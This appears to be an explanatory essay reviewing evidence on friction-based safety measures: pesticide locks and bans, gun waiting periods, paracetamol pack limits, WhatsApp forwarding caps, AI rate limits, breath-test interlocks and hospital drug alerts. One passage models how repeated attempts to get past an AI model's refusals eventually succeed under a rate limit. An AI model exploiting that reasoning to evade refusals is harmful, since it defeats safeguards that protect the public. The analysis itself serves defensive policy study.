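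The researchers had also worried that the box might make things worse by bringing pesticides in from the fields. Farmers could choose where to put it, and about 95 percent put it on the land around their house. The researchers saw no sign that this raised the number of poisonings, though keeping pesticides close to home can't have helped prevent them.

### What the bans did

Meanwhile, between 2008 and 2011, Sri Lanka phased in a ban on the three pesticides that were causing most of the deaths. Using police records, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, found that pesticide suicides halved between 2011 and 2015, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people. Suicides by other methods rose only slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1, and the total fell by 21 percent.

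The small rise in suicides by other methods understates how many people switched methods. Knipe and colleagues projected the trends of 2001 to 2010 forward and compared them with what happened. In 2015, pesticide suicides were 51 percent below the projection, or 937 fewer deaths, and suicides by other methods were 23 percent above it, or 394 more deaths. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 43 percent, but the 23 percent in its table fits better with the fall in the total.) If all of those extra deaths were due to switching, substitution offset about 42 percent of the reduction in pesticide suicides. Total suicides were still 14 percent below the projection, which Knipe and colleagues estimate as 495 fewer deaths that year, with a confidence interval of 191 to 828.

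The ban was national, so there was no unaffected part of the country to compare against, and something else might have caused the fall. Knipe and colleagues considered unemployment, medical care and a general drop in pesticide use, and judged that none of them would have produced such a sudden change. Rice yields rose over the period, so farmers could evidently manage with other products, and the ban harmed legitimate users much less than a ban with no alternative would have.

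Comparing the effects of the ban and the lock isn't quite fair, because Pearson and colleagues counted all poisonings, fatal or not, while Knipe and colleagues counted only deaths. The trial also ran from 2011 to 2016, when the bans were already in force or nearly in force, so it could only measure what a lock added to them.

*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients admitted to ten hospitals for self-poisoning between 2002 and 2019. After the first bans, the share of these patients who had taken a pesticide fell by about 15 percent, and the share of pesticide patients who died fell by 67 percent.

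A fall of 15 percent is within the range that the lock trial could not rule out, so the bans may have prevented few more self-poisonings than the locks did. The bans mainly made people who still took a pesticide far more likely to survive. A lock can't do this because it doesn't make the pesticide less toxic. Better hospital care may explain part of the improvement in survival, but care would more likely have improved gradually, and the change in survival coincided with the bans.

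### Banning the wrong products

Sri Lanka later restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Noghrehchi and colleagues date the effect of these restrictions from 2015. The share of poisonings that involved pesticides did not change (rate ratio 1.02). Case fatality nearly doubled (rate ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.39 to 2.83), but it stayed well below its level before the first bans.

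The most likely reason is that people took products that were more toxic and still on sale. In the substitution formula, r was greater than 1. Noghrehchi and colleagues suspect that the result would have been much worse if the government had banned the less toxic products before the most dangerous ones.

This finding is less certain than the one about the first bans. Fewer hospitals took part after 2016, and again there was no comparison group. Some people who took a mild product may never have needed a referral hospital, so removing that product could have changed which patients appeared in the records. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and a regulator could check for the danger in advance by asking what people will use instead.

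Governments have milder options than a ban, such as training sellers to turn away customers who seem at risk, or restricting sales to people with an occupational licence. Lim and colleagues found that bans reduced pesticide suicides more often than licences did. But in Finland, deaths from one pesticide fell by 63 percent after the government required a licence to buy it, and suicides by other methods did not rise.

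### Waiting periods for guns

Some US states make gun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they can collect the gun. The wait delays the purchase but doesn't change who can buy a gun. The aim is to let a suicidal or murderous mood pass before the buyer is armed.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes elsewhere in the same years. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. Homicides by other means did not rise, but in some versions of the analysis, suicides by other methods appeared to offset part of the fall in gun suicides.

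A state might adopt a waiting period just as violence is changing for some other reason. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait in 1994. Gun homicides again fell by 17 percent, and gun suicides fell by 6 percent. An earlier study of the same law by Ludwig and Cook found a fall only in gun suicides among people over 55, as Bloomberg's *Hundreds Shot Dead Every Year Because States Don’t Have Waiting Periods* recounts. Luca and colleagues argue that Ludwig and Cook misclassified some states, and code 16 states differently. Their own suicide result does not hold up once the analysis allows each state to have its own long-term trend.

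Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect on suicide but disagreed about homicide. Edwards and colleagues studied the years 1990 to 2013 and found 2 to 5 percent fewer gun suicides, no matching rise in other suicides, and no effect on homicides (reported in Medical Xpress, 2018).

The most sceptical re-analysis came from Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, they estimated the effects of ten kinds of gun law together, to separate the effect of each law from those of the others. They looked at year-to-year changes in death rates in the five years after each law took effect. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 2 percent and gun homicides by 1 percent, but both estimates were very uncertain. They put the probability that waiting periods reduce gun suicides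 at 71 percent, and the probability that they reduce gun homicides at 53 percent.

Their method favors small effects because it starts by assuming, based on a survey of experts, that a single law is unlikely to change gun deaths by more than about 20 percent in either direction, so weak data can't move the estimate far from zero. Their plausible range for homicide still runs from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which excludes Luca and colleagues' estimate of 17 percent.

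Recent estimates for suicide are higher. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) found a 12 percent fall in gun suicides, or 0.92 per 100,000 people, with no sign of substitution. This work is preliminary, and an August 2025 draft by Hadah and Compta put the fall at 0.5 per 100,000. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) summarises another study, in which waiting periods were associated with 13 percent fewer gun suicides. Waiting periods therefore probably have a modest effect on suicide, but its size is unsettled.

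Arnold and Priestley found in 2025 that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent and total suicides by 2 percent, according to *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from the social science data archive ICPSR. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Buyers closer to the border could avoid a wait of several days by driving for less than an hour, so they faced less friction.

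A waiting period affects only new purchases, so people who already have a gun at home face no delay. This alone would keep its effect small even if every buyer's crisis passed within the week. RAND (2026) reports that 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states is associated with the rate of household gun ownership.

### Harm against other people

Some violence against others is also impulsive. Luca and colleagues cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10 percent after the local American football team unexpectedly loses. The economists Koenig and Schindler studied the months after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, when interest in buying guns jumped nationwide. According to Tilburg University's description of their results, states with waiting periods had fewer gun sales and fewer gun murders in those months than states with instant sales.

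Schell and colleagues found a different pattern when they grouped the laws by type. Rules about buying and possessing guns, which include waiting periods, background checks and age limits, together reduced gun suicides by 12 percent but had no clear effect on gun homicides. Rules about carrying, storing and using guns reduced gun homicides by 20 percent. Purchase rules may still prevent some homicides if they require more than a wait. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) found lower homicide rates in states that require a permit to buy a gun, but not in states that require only a background check. RAND also expressed more confidence in permits in its final review of the field, which covers 207 studies, than in earlier editions.

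The cooling-off argument applies to people who would harm others in a temper, such as a dismissed employee who wants to wipe the team's files, but not to someone who has planned an attack for weeks and can start the waiting period earlier. Planners are also less likely to be attached to one method. They will compare ways of getting the result they want, so a larger share of them should switch when one way becomes harder.

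Making the available means less harmful applies better to attackers, because it doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind. A determined attacker who can obtain only weaker means will usually do less damage. The later Sri Lankan bans are a warning here too, because an attacker who loses access to one tool may turn to a worse one, and might look for the most harmful option left rather than take what is at hand, as suicidal people mostly did.

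These percentages do not carry over to attacks on others. Each suicide is one death, so 14 percent fewer suicides means 14 percent fewer deaths. But attacks vary enormously in how many people they kill, so preventing 14 percent of them could still leave nearly all of the deaths.

A lock is weaker when the person it is meant to stop has the key, and the same problem applies to AI safeguards. Of the six groups of gun laws that Schell and colleagues examined separately, the clearest benefit came from laws requiring owners to store guns where children can't reach them, with 6 percent fewer total gun deaths. Under these laws, the owner has the key and the lock is meant to stop children, although the figthe figure covers all ages and can't show that the laws kept guns from children in particular. A one-hour delay before an AI agent deletes files is weaker if the employee who wants the files gone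 can also switch off the delay.

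## Limits on quantity

A quantity limit affects only people who reach it, whereas a waiting period for guns delays every buyer, including the great majority who mean no harm. Someone who withdraws £40 never notices a cash machine's daily limit, but a thief with a stolen card and its PIN has to come back every day, which gives the owner time to cancel the card. Governments limit sales of some ingredients of illegal drugs on the same principle.

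Suppose a person wants an amount Q, can get at most q at a time, and pays an extra cost k for every round after the first. The limit then adds

f = k × (⌈Q/q⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. For anyone who wants no more than q, f is zero. If an email service allows 100 messages a day, someone who sends 40 pays nothing, while an advertiser who wants to send 100,000 in one day needs 1,000 accounts. That is prohibitive if each new account takes an hour's work. If a program can open one in ten seconds, the other 999 take less than three hours.

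A limit on quantity can work without anyone judging a user's intentions, but only if harmful users want more than ordinary users do and k is high enough to matter. Britain's experience with painkillers shows how hard it is to tell whether a limit has met those conditions.

### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998 the British government reduced the maximum pack size of paracetamol (acetaminophen) that shops and pharmacies could sell without a prescription. Interviews with patients had suggested that many overdoses were impulsive and involved medicine already in the house, so smaller packs would leave less at hand in a crisis. People could still buy a packet for a headache at any supermarket.

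Average deaths in England and Wales fell from 212 a year in the six years before the change to 154 in the six years after, according to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007). These averages can't show whether the law caused the fall, because deaths might already have been falling or something else might have changed at the same time.

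Interrupted time-series analysis deals with the first of these problems. Researchers fit one straight line to the figures before the law and another to the figures after it, usually in a single equation:

deaths at time t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × L + β₃ × (time since the law) + error

L is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the law. β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop when the law takes effect, and β₃ measures any change in the trend from then on.

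The further researchers project an old trend to estimate a law's effect, the more their estimate depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued. In an invented example, deaths rise by 2 a year and reach 100 in the last year before a law. They drop to 85 in the first year after it and keep falling by 3 a year. On the old trend, there would have been 102 deaths in that first year, so the law appears to have prevented 17. By the sixth year, the old trend gives 112 deaths and the actual number is 70, a gap of 42. If deaths would have levelled off at 100 without the law, the gap is only 30.

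*Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) applied this method to yearly figures from 1993 to 2004. It found a sudden drop of 2.69 deaths per million people when the law came in, from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997. To test whether the drop was specific to paracetamol, the researchers divided the death rates from four other causes by the paracetamol rate and looked for a change in each ratio. Deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen similarly. Morgan and colleagues concluded that the law might simply have coincided with a general decline in fatal drug poisoning.

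Their own figures are slightly more favorable to the law than that. Paracetamol deaths dropped more sharply than suicides that didn't involve drugs and, at first, than deaths from medicines that combine paracetamol with something else. Buckley and Gunnell also objected to the two comparisons that had shown no difference. The law limited aspirin packs too, so a similar fall in aspirin deaths could mean that both limits worked. Doctors were moving patients to newer antidepressants that are less dangerous in overdose, which would have reduced antidepressant deaths anyway.

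Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used a longer and more finely divided series, with 23 quarters before the law and 45 after. They counted only deaths in which paracetamol was the sole drug and the coroner recorded either suicide or an open verdict, which means the person's intent was unclear. After the law, there were on average 17 fewer deaths a quarter than expected from the earlier trend. That is a 43 percent reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years.

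The two teams agree that deaths dropped at about the time of the law, but disagree about what would have happened without it. Morgan and colleagues judged this mainly from deaths involving other drugs. Hawton and colleagues projected the earlier, rising trend in paracetamol deaths and then adjusted for other suicides. Suicides involving other drugs also ended up 25 percent below their projected level, but without a sudden drop in 1998, and adjusting for them barely changed the result.

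The true effect is probably smaller than 43 percent. Hawton and colleagues estimated 35 percent when they assumed that deaths would have stopped rising without the law. A cruder comparison gives a reduction of 24 percent. It assumes that paracetamol suicides would have fallen anyway to 75 percent of the projected level, matching the 25 percent fall in suicides involving other drugs. The actual figure was 57 percent of the projected level, which is 24 percent lower than 75. This estimate could be too low, since safer antidepressants account for some of the fall in the other deaths.

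The finding also depends on when the analysis starts. Manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law. When Hawton and colleagues moved the starting point to that month, deaths were still significantly lower than projected, but the sudden drop disappeared. A gradual change in packs might well produce a gradual fall in deaths, so this doesn't refute the law's effect, but it removes the feature that best distinguished that effect from a general trend.

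Lim and colleagues report that paracetamol suicides were 40 percent lower after the law, while suicides by other methods were almost unchanged. They took these figures from the analysis by Hawton and colleagues, so their review doesn't independently confirm them.

### Smaller overdoses

The limit may have done more to reduce the size of overdoses than their number. Hospital admissions fell by 11 to 31 percent in five of the six studies that Steeg and colleagues describe, but most of those studies followed patients for only a year or two. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) covered a longer period and found no decline in non-fatal overdoses at an Oxford hospital, which averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards. It describes the fall in the size of overdoses as perhaps the most convincing evidence that the law reduced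 deaths. As with Sri Lanka's first pesticide bans, the main benefit seems to have been that each self-poisoning did less harm.

Gunnell and colleagues also checked whether the limits harmed ordinary patients. Some people might have switched to anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause stomach bleeding. Hospital admissions for such bleeding did not rise, although growing use of ulcer medicines could have hidden an increase.

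In 2001 Ireland set a limit on paracetamol pack sizes a quarter lower than Britain's, but the typical overdose there was no smaller than in England. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2011) compared 4,858 non-fatal overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 across Ireland. In both countries the amounts clustered around the legal pack sizes and their multiples, which suggests that people often take whole packs. Overdoses were no smaller in Ireland because people there used about a quarter more packs.

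Weak enforcement is one likely reason. Researchers who visited shops in Dublin after the law found that half of the pharmacies and most other shops would sell them more than the limit. In the formula, q was lower but k was close to zero. The comparison may also be misleading because many patients in Ireland pay a fee for emergency care. If the fee kept people who had taken smaller overdoses at home, the hospital figures would overstate the size of Irish overdoses.

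Enforcement was imperfect in Britain too. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which 46 percent of overdose patients had bought medicine in ways that the law and the voluntary guidance for shops were meant to prevent. Gunnell and colleagues, however, interviewed 60 patients in Oxford and heard of few breaches.

Scotland has the same limit as England, yet the early Scottish studies found no effect on deaths. Ali, Radley and De Paoli (2025), in *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, counted about 5,800 hospital admissions a year there between 2010 and 2021, with no sustained fall. Their data begin twelve years after the law, so they can't show whether the problem would have been worse without the limit. They also write that the law cut deaths and liver transplants by 61 percent, but Hawton and colleagues' 61 percent figure was for transplant registrations, and it was no longer statistically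 significant under their more cautious method.

Australia reduced its own paracetamol pack sizes in February 2025. Its medicines regulator, the TGA, had counted about 50 deaths a year from paracetamol overdose, with the highest rates of intentional overdose among adolescents and young adults. Whitehead (2025) reports in *Paracetamol restrictions updated as self-harm levels remain high in women* that customers can still buy larger packs if they speak to a pharmacist. This gives someone with chronic pain a legitimate way past the limit.

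It is too early to know whether the Australian limits work. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,092 admissions in New South Wales, all from before the limits took effect. Of the people who had intentionally poisoned themselves, 22 percent were readmitted for the same reason during the study. Chidiac and colleagues expect pack limits to make overdoses less severe but not to stop people from repeating them, because the underlying illness or addiction remains. The painkiller manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser partly funded the research.

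### Who gets past the limit

Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, asked 127 consecutive patients at one Oxford hospital where they had got the paracetamol. 77 percent already had it at home, 17 percent had bought it for the overdose, and 6 percent had used both sources.

Most of these patients did not run into the limit on the day. If it helped them, it did so earlier, by reducing how much the household kept at home. Unlike the Sri Lankan storage boxes, the limit can stop an impulsive person without any effort from the family. But a family that buys a packet every week can build up a large stock without exceeding the limit.

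The people who bought medicine for the purpose took about twice as much as those who used what was at home. They also scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent (11 versus 7, out of a possible 38) and needed the antidote more often. These people had faced the limit directly, and many evidently got past it. The study can't show whether they would have taken more without it.

Only 22 patients had bought all of the medicine, and 79 percent of the whole sample were between 12 and 24 years old. The study also took place late in the Covid pandemic, when some households may still have had extra medicine. Even so, the pattern is consistent with friction doing least against people who plan ahead. Brand and colleagues recommend smaller packs and safer storage at home. The Irish figures suggest that smaller packs will achieve little unless buying several also becomes harder.

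### Forwarding on WhatsApp

Information is harder to ration than medicine because it is easier to copy. The messaging service WhatsApp tried to ration it after false rumours spread through the app in India and Brazil. The company limited how many chats, whether with one person or a group, a user could forward a message to at once. An early version of the app allowed 256. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* announced a test with a limit of five chats in India, while the limit elsewhere was 20. Meyer (2019), in *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages*, reports that the company extended the limit of five to the rest of the world in January 2019.

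In April 2020 WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide, and it introduced a stricter limit. If a message had already passed through a long chain of forwards, users could now forward it to only one chat at a time. Within weeks the number of these "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70 percent, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

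The stricter limit was well targeted. It doesn't affect someone who sends holiday photographs to family and friends, because those messages haven't been forwarded many times. A determined user can still forward a rumour to one chat after another, which takes a few seconds each time.

But both percentages count forwarded messages of all kinds, including prayers, jokes and public health advice, and the company wanted to reduce misinformation. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, so nobody can check how much of the drop was misinformation. If people give up more readily on forwarding a joke than an alarming rumour, misinformation fell by less than 70 percent.

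Independent researchers modelled the effect before the one-chat limit existed. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and mapped which groups shared members. They then simulated a rumour spreading through the resulting network like an infection. Users start out susceptible, become exposed when the rumour appears in one of their groups, and become infected when they decide to pass it on. The researchers varied how tempting the rumour was to share and whether an infected user could send it to 5, 20 or 256 groups.

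Lower limits slowed the rumour by a factor of ten in the paper's main results and by up to a hundred in its conclusion, which compares the limit of five with the original 256. But a highly shareable rumour still reached the whole network.

Some simple arithmetic, cruder than their model, shows why. Multiply the chance that a reader forwards a message by the number of groups they send it to and the number of readers in each group. The result is the number of new spreaders that each spreader creates, and the message dies out only if that number is below 1. With 100 readers in each group:

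| Share of readers who forward the message | Limit of 20 groups | Limit of 5 groups | Limit of 1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 100 | 25 | 5 |

Cutting the limit from 20 groups to 5 slows both messages but stops neither. A limit of one group stops the duller message, but the more exciting one still spreads. The table assumes that groups don't overlap and that nobody forwards the same message twice. The first assumption makes the spread look too fast, and the second makes it look too slow.

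Slowing a message can still prevent harm if people lose interest before it has travelled far. About 80 percent of the images that Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared within two days. Delay also gives fact-checkers time to respond, and Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp use that time to disable forwarding for suspect content. But there may be very little time. When they modelled the spread of a rumour using the actual intervals between posts in India, it reached 60 percent of users within 200 minutes, even with a forwarding limit of five.

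These results cover only public political groups, where strangers mix and messages probably spread faster than they do among relatives. They suggest that the limit is least effective against the content that spreads best, including false stories that professional campaigners design to alarm people.

A newer WhatsApp limit may separate ordinary users from spammers more cleanly, because it counts only messages to people who haven't replied, which spammers send far more often than other people. The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025) reports that the company was testing this monthly cap in October 2025. Regular one-to-one chats would not be affected, according to Pavithran's *New WhatsApp limits could block messages to people who don’t reply*. A person could therefore still send 200 messages a day to friends, but a company that writes to 200 strangers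 would soon reach the cap. A simple count of messages would not distinguish the two.

### Quotas on AI services

AI companies limit their customers' use in two main ways. A quota caps the total over a period, such as the number of images an account can create in a day. A rate limit caps the speed, such as the number of requests a minute. A common form of rate limit gives each account a store of B credits. Each request uses one, and the store refills at r credits a minute until it is full. In T minutes an account can therefore make at most

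B + r × T

requests. If B is 60 and r is 10, a user can send 60 requests in a burst without noticing any limit, but no more than 14,460 in a day.

Companies use these limits largely to share out computing power and control costs. Any protection against misuse is partly a by-product, as it was when paper court records took hours to search. Customers who pay more usually get higher limits, so a fraudster with enough money can often buy one.

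How much protection a limit gives depends on how many uses the harm requires.

| Harm | What a limit can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Reduce the number of messages from each account | New accounts are cheap |
| Fraud | Reduce the number of people one account can approach | The fraudster has chosen a single rich victim |
| Sexual images of real people made without their consent | Reduce the number of victims | One image is enough to harm a victim |
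| Dangerous technical advice | Slow down repeated attempts to get past a refusal | The first good answer is enough |
| An AI agent's mistaken deletions | Keep the loss small | One command deletes everything |

The last row depends partly on what the company counts. A limit of ten delete commands an hour won't protect a production database, because an agent needs only one command to delete it. A limit of 1,000 deleted records an hour would stop the same mistake early. Similarly, a limit on how much text a model produces restricts a long novel more than a short fraudulent email.

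With dangerous advice, a limit can help before the first good answer but not after it. Suppose a model refuses a request but gives in to one attempt in 100, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt to get past a model's refusals has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a user limited to 20 attempts a day has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once on the first day and a 99.8 percent chance within 30 days. Without the limit, a program could make the same 600 attempts in minutes. The delay helps much only if the company reviews refused requests and closes the account during those 30 days.

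A quota also applies only to people who need the company's service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer is limited only by the machine's speed, much as a limit on how much medicine a shop can sell doesn't affect someone who already has plenty at home.

The studies of painkillers and forwarding did not measure quotas on AI services, so the case for using quotas against misuse rests on how they are expected to work rather than on measured results. An AI company could test them by randomly assigning different limits to new customers and comparing how much confirmed spam or fraud followed. It would have to count abuse per person instead of per account, because a spammer who split the same work across ten accounts would otherwise look like ten users who had each cut their spam by 90 percent.

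## Interlocks and hard stops in machines, cars and hospitals

An interlock blocks an action until a safety condition is met. A lift, for example, won't move until its doors are closed. Passengers don't have to notice the doors or read a warning, so the interlock protects distracted passengers as well as careful ones. A quantity limit has no such test, so it treats the tenth deletion of the day the same way whether it is harmless or disastrous.

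Other safety checks rely on people's attention to different degrees. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss, such as a word processor's prompt to save a document before closing it. It doesn't protect someone who clicks without reading. A hard stop is a warning that the user can't override, as when an online form rejects a date of birth in the future. A two-hand control lets a metal press run only while the operator holds down two buttons, placed far enough away that neither hand can be under the press. A two-person rule prevents anyone from completing an action alone. For example, a bank vault might open only with two keys held by different employees, so that a thief on the staff would need an accomplice.

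How well an interlock works depends on how closely the condition it tests matches the danger. Closed doors, for example, are a reliable sign that a lift can move safely. If the match is poor, the interlock will block many safe actions, which gives people a reason to bypass it.

### Breath tests before driving

An ignition interlock is a breath tester that keeps a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. US courts and licensing departments order people to install one after a drink-driving conviction. Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov (2026), in *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)*, describe the usual design. The car starts only if the breath sample shows less than a set level of alcohol, for example 0.02 grams per 100 millilitres of blood, a quarter of the level at which US researchers usually count a driver as impaired. Many devices photograph the driver or require a practised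 hum, so that a sober friend can't easily take the test. They often require further samples during the journey. In California, drivers must also take the car to the installer every 60 days to have the device calibrated.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Maryland, published in 1999, of nearly 1,400 drivers with several offences. About half had to use an interlock for a year, while the others had to avoid drinking before they drove and report to a probation officer. According to Hedin and colleagues, 2.4 percent of the interlock group committed another drink-driving offence that year, compared with 6.7 percent of the other group, which makes the interlock group's rate 64 percent lower.

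The device itself may have worked even better than that. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, note that only 64 percent of the interlock group had one installed. If the other 36 percent had reoffended at the same rate as the comparison group, they would account for all of the interlock group's offences (0.36 × 6.7 = 2.4). Some of those without interlocks probably drove less, so drivers with interlocks may have committed some of the offences, but they must have committed very few.

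The benefit ended when the device was removed. Among drivers who had not offended in the first year, 3.5 percent of the interlock group and 2.6 percent of the group without one offended in the second. Elder and colleagues found the same pattern in their review of 15 studies. In the nine that followed drivers who installed an interlock, the median re-arrest rate was 75 percent lower than for comparison drivers while the device was in the car, but only 7 percent lower afterwards. Most of these studies were not randomised, and interlock users tended to be older and richer. But those differences can't explain why the same people's re-arrest rates rose sharply after removal.

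Some states let drivers remove the interlock only after a period without violations. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports reoffending rates of 1.7 and 3.7 percent in two states with such a rule, and 5.6 and 6 percent in two states without one. Four states are too few to show that the rule caused the difference.

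### An interlock against a ban

The usual alternative to an interlock is a suspended licence, which is a ban on driving. Many suspended drivers drive anyway, because their cars still start and the risk of getting caught may seem acceptable. An interlock lets the same people drive legally if they are sober.

Drivers with interlocks drive more than those with suspended licences, and some of them crash. Elder and colleagues cite a California study in which interlock users were 84 percent more likely to have a crash than comparison drivers, though no more likely than Californian drivers in general. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had more than three times as many crashes as those with suspended licences, but about the same number of single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a proxy for drunk driving. Interlocks are better at preventing drunk crashes, but suspensions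 can still lead to fewer crashes overall because they also prevent some sober driving, including driving to work.

Offenders often prefer the ban. Elder and colleagues estimate that generally less than 10 percent of those eligible join an interlock programme. Hedin and colleagues describe interviews with six people in New York State who had ignored an order to install one. Their main reasons were the cost, the stigma, distrust of the authorities and a belief that nobody would enforce the order. Some still drove, but took routes where they expected fewer police. In New Mexico, about half of offenders complied with such orders. Compliance reached nearly 75 percent in Santa Fe County while courts put people who refused under house arrest.

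Low uptake reduced the benefit of interlocks in California. In 2019 the state began to require them for repeat offenders and for drivers who had injured someone, while a pilot programme that covered all offenders in four counties expired. The rules became stricter in 54 counties and looser in four, and Hedin and colleagues compared how reoffending changed in the two groups. They estimate that installing an interlock within two years of an arrest reduces the chance of a new drink-driving arrest by 17 percent and of an alcohol-related crash by 25 percent. These reductions are well below the 64 percent in Maryland, partly because the two years include time before installation and after removal.

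Only 14.5 percent of California's drink-driving arrests in 2021 led to the installation of an interlock within two years. If the drivers who installed one were typical, interlocks reduced re-arrests statewide by about 2.5 percent (0.145 × 0.17). *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov, 2024), the state's official evaluation, also describes the overall effect of the 2019 law as modest. It finds that the devices reduce new arrests most among first-time offenders, whom the law mostly leaves out. A bill to include all first-time offenders failed in 2026, although the legislature passed harsher penalties, according to Police1's *Calif. passes bills to harshen DUI penalties* (2026).

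It is harder to establish whether interlock laws save lives. In *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021) compared every state except California from 2001 to 2019. They counted impaired drivers in fatal crashes. To allow for safer cars and heavier traffic, they also counted drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired. Compared with having no interlock law, laws that covered only repeat offenders were associated with 9 percent fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes, laws that also covered drivers with very high alcohol levels with 20 percent fewer, and laws that covered all offenders with 26 percent fewer. Two earlier national studies had found 15 and 7 percent.

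The estimate of 7 percent is easier to believe than the 26 percent fall, which the devices alone could hardly produce. Elder and colleagues cite an estimate that 35 to 40 percent of drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier drink-driving offence. If half of those drivers had an interlock that stopped 75 percent of their drunk driving, deaths among drinking drivers would fall by at most 15 percent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75), and many of those with an earlier offence would have returned the device years before the crash. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an interlock may also deter people who have never had one. But states with strict interlock laws may also enforce their other drink-driving laws more strictly, and the researchers had no consistent way to measure enforcement.

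### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, hospital software usually shows an alert. Most alerts are soft stops, which doctors can override, and they usually do. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that doctors at another large teaching hospital overrode 88 percent of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, even though the software classed all of them as very severe.

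The doctors were usually right to override the alerts. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. The software checked for interactions over too long an interval and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. A single combination of blood thinners produced half of the alerts. If the reviewed cases were typical, pharmacists would have recommended changes in about 1,100 of the roughly 33,900 overrides, or one in 31. A doctor who is used to dismissing the other 30 may well dismiss that one too.

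A hospital could respond by making the alert harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues tested this with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, starting in August 2006. The alert was about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes dangerous bleeding more likely. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to standard practice or to a "nearly hard stop" that was much harder to get past. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 triggered an alert. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. The nearly hard stop succeeded 57 percent of the time (111 of 194 alerts), compared with 14 percent under standard practice (20 of 148).

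The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had given up orders at the same rate as under standard practice, they would have given up about 26 of the 194, so the new alert stopped about 85 more. There were four known delays, or about one for every 21 extra orders stopped. That might be worthwhile if many of the other patients would have bled, but the trial's main result counted orders, not bleeding. There is little evidence on how drug alerts in general affect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, found only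 eight that qualified and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

The nearly hard stop had the same weakness as a soft alert. The software could detect that a patient was about to receive both drugs, but not whether the patient needed both. A doctor who knew the patient did could dismiss a soft alert. The nearly hard stop took away much of the doctor's power to correct the software in this way, without making the software any more accurate.

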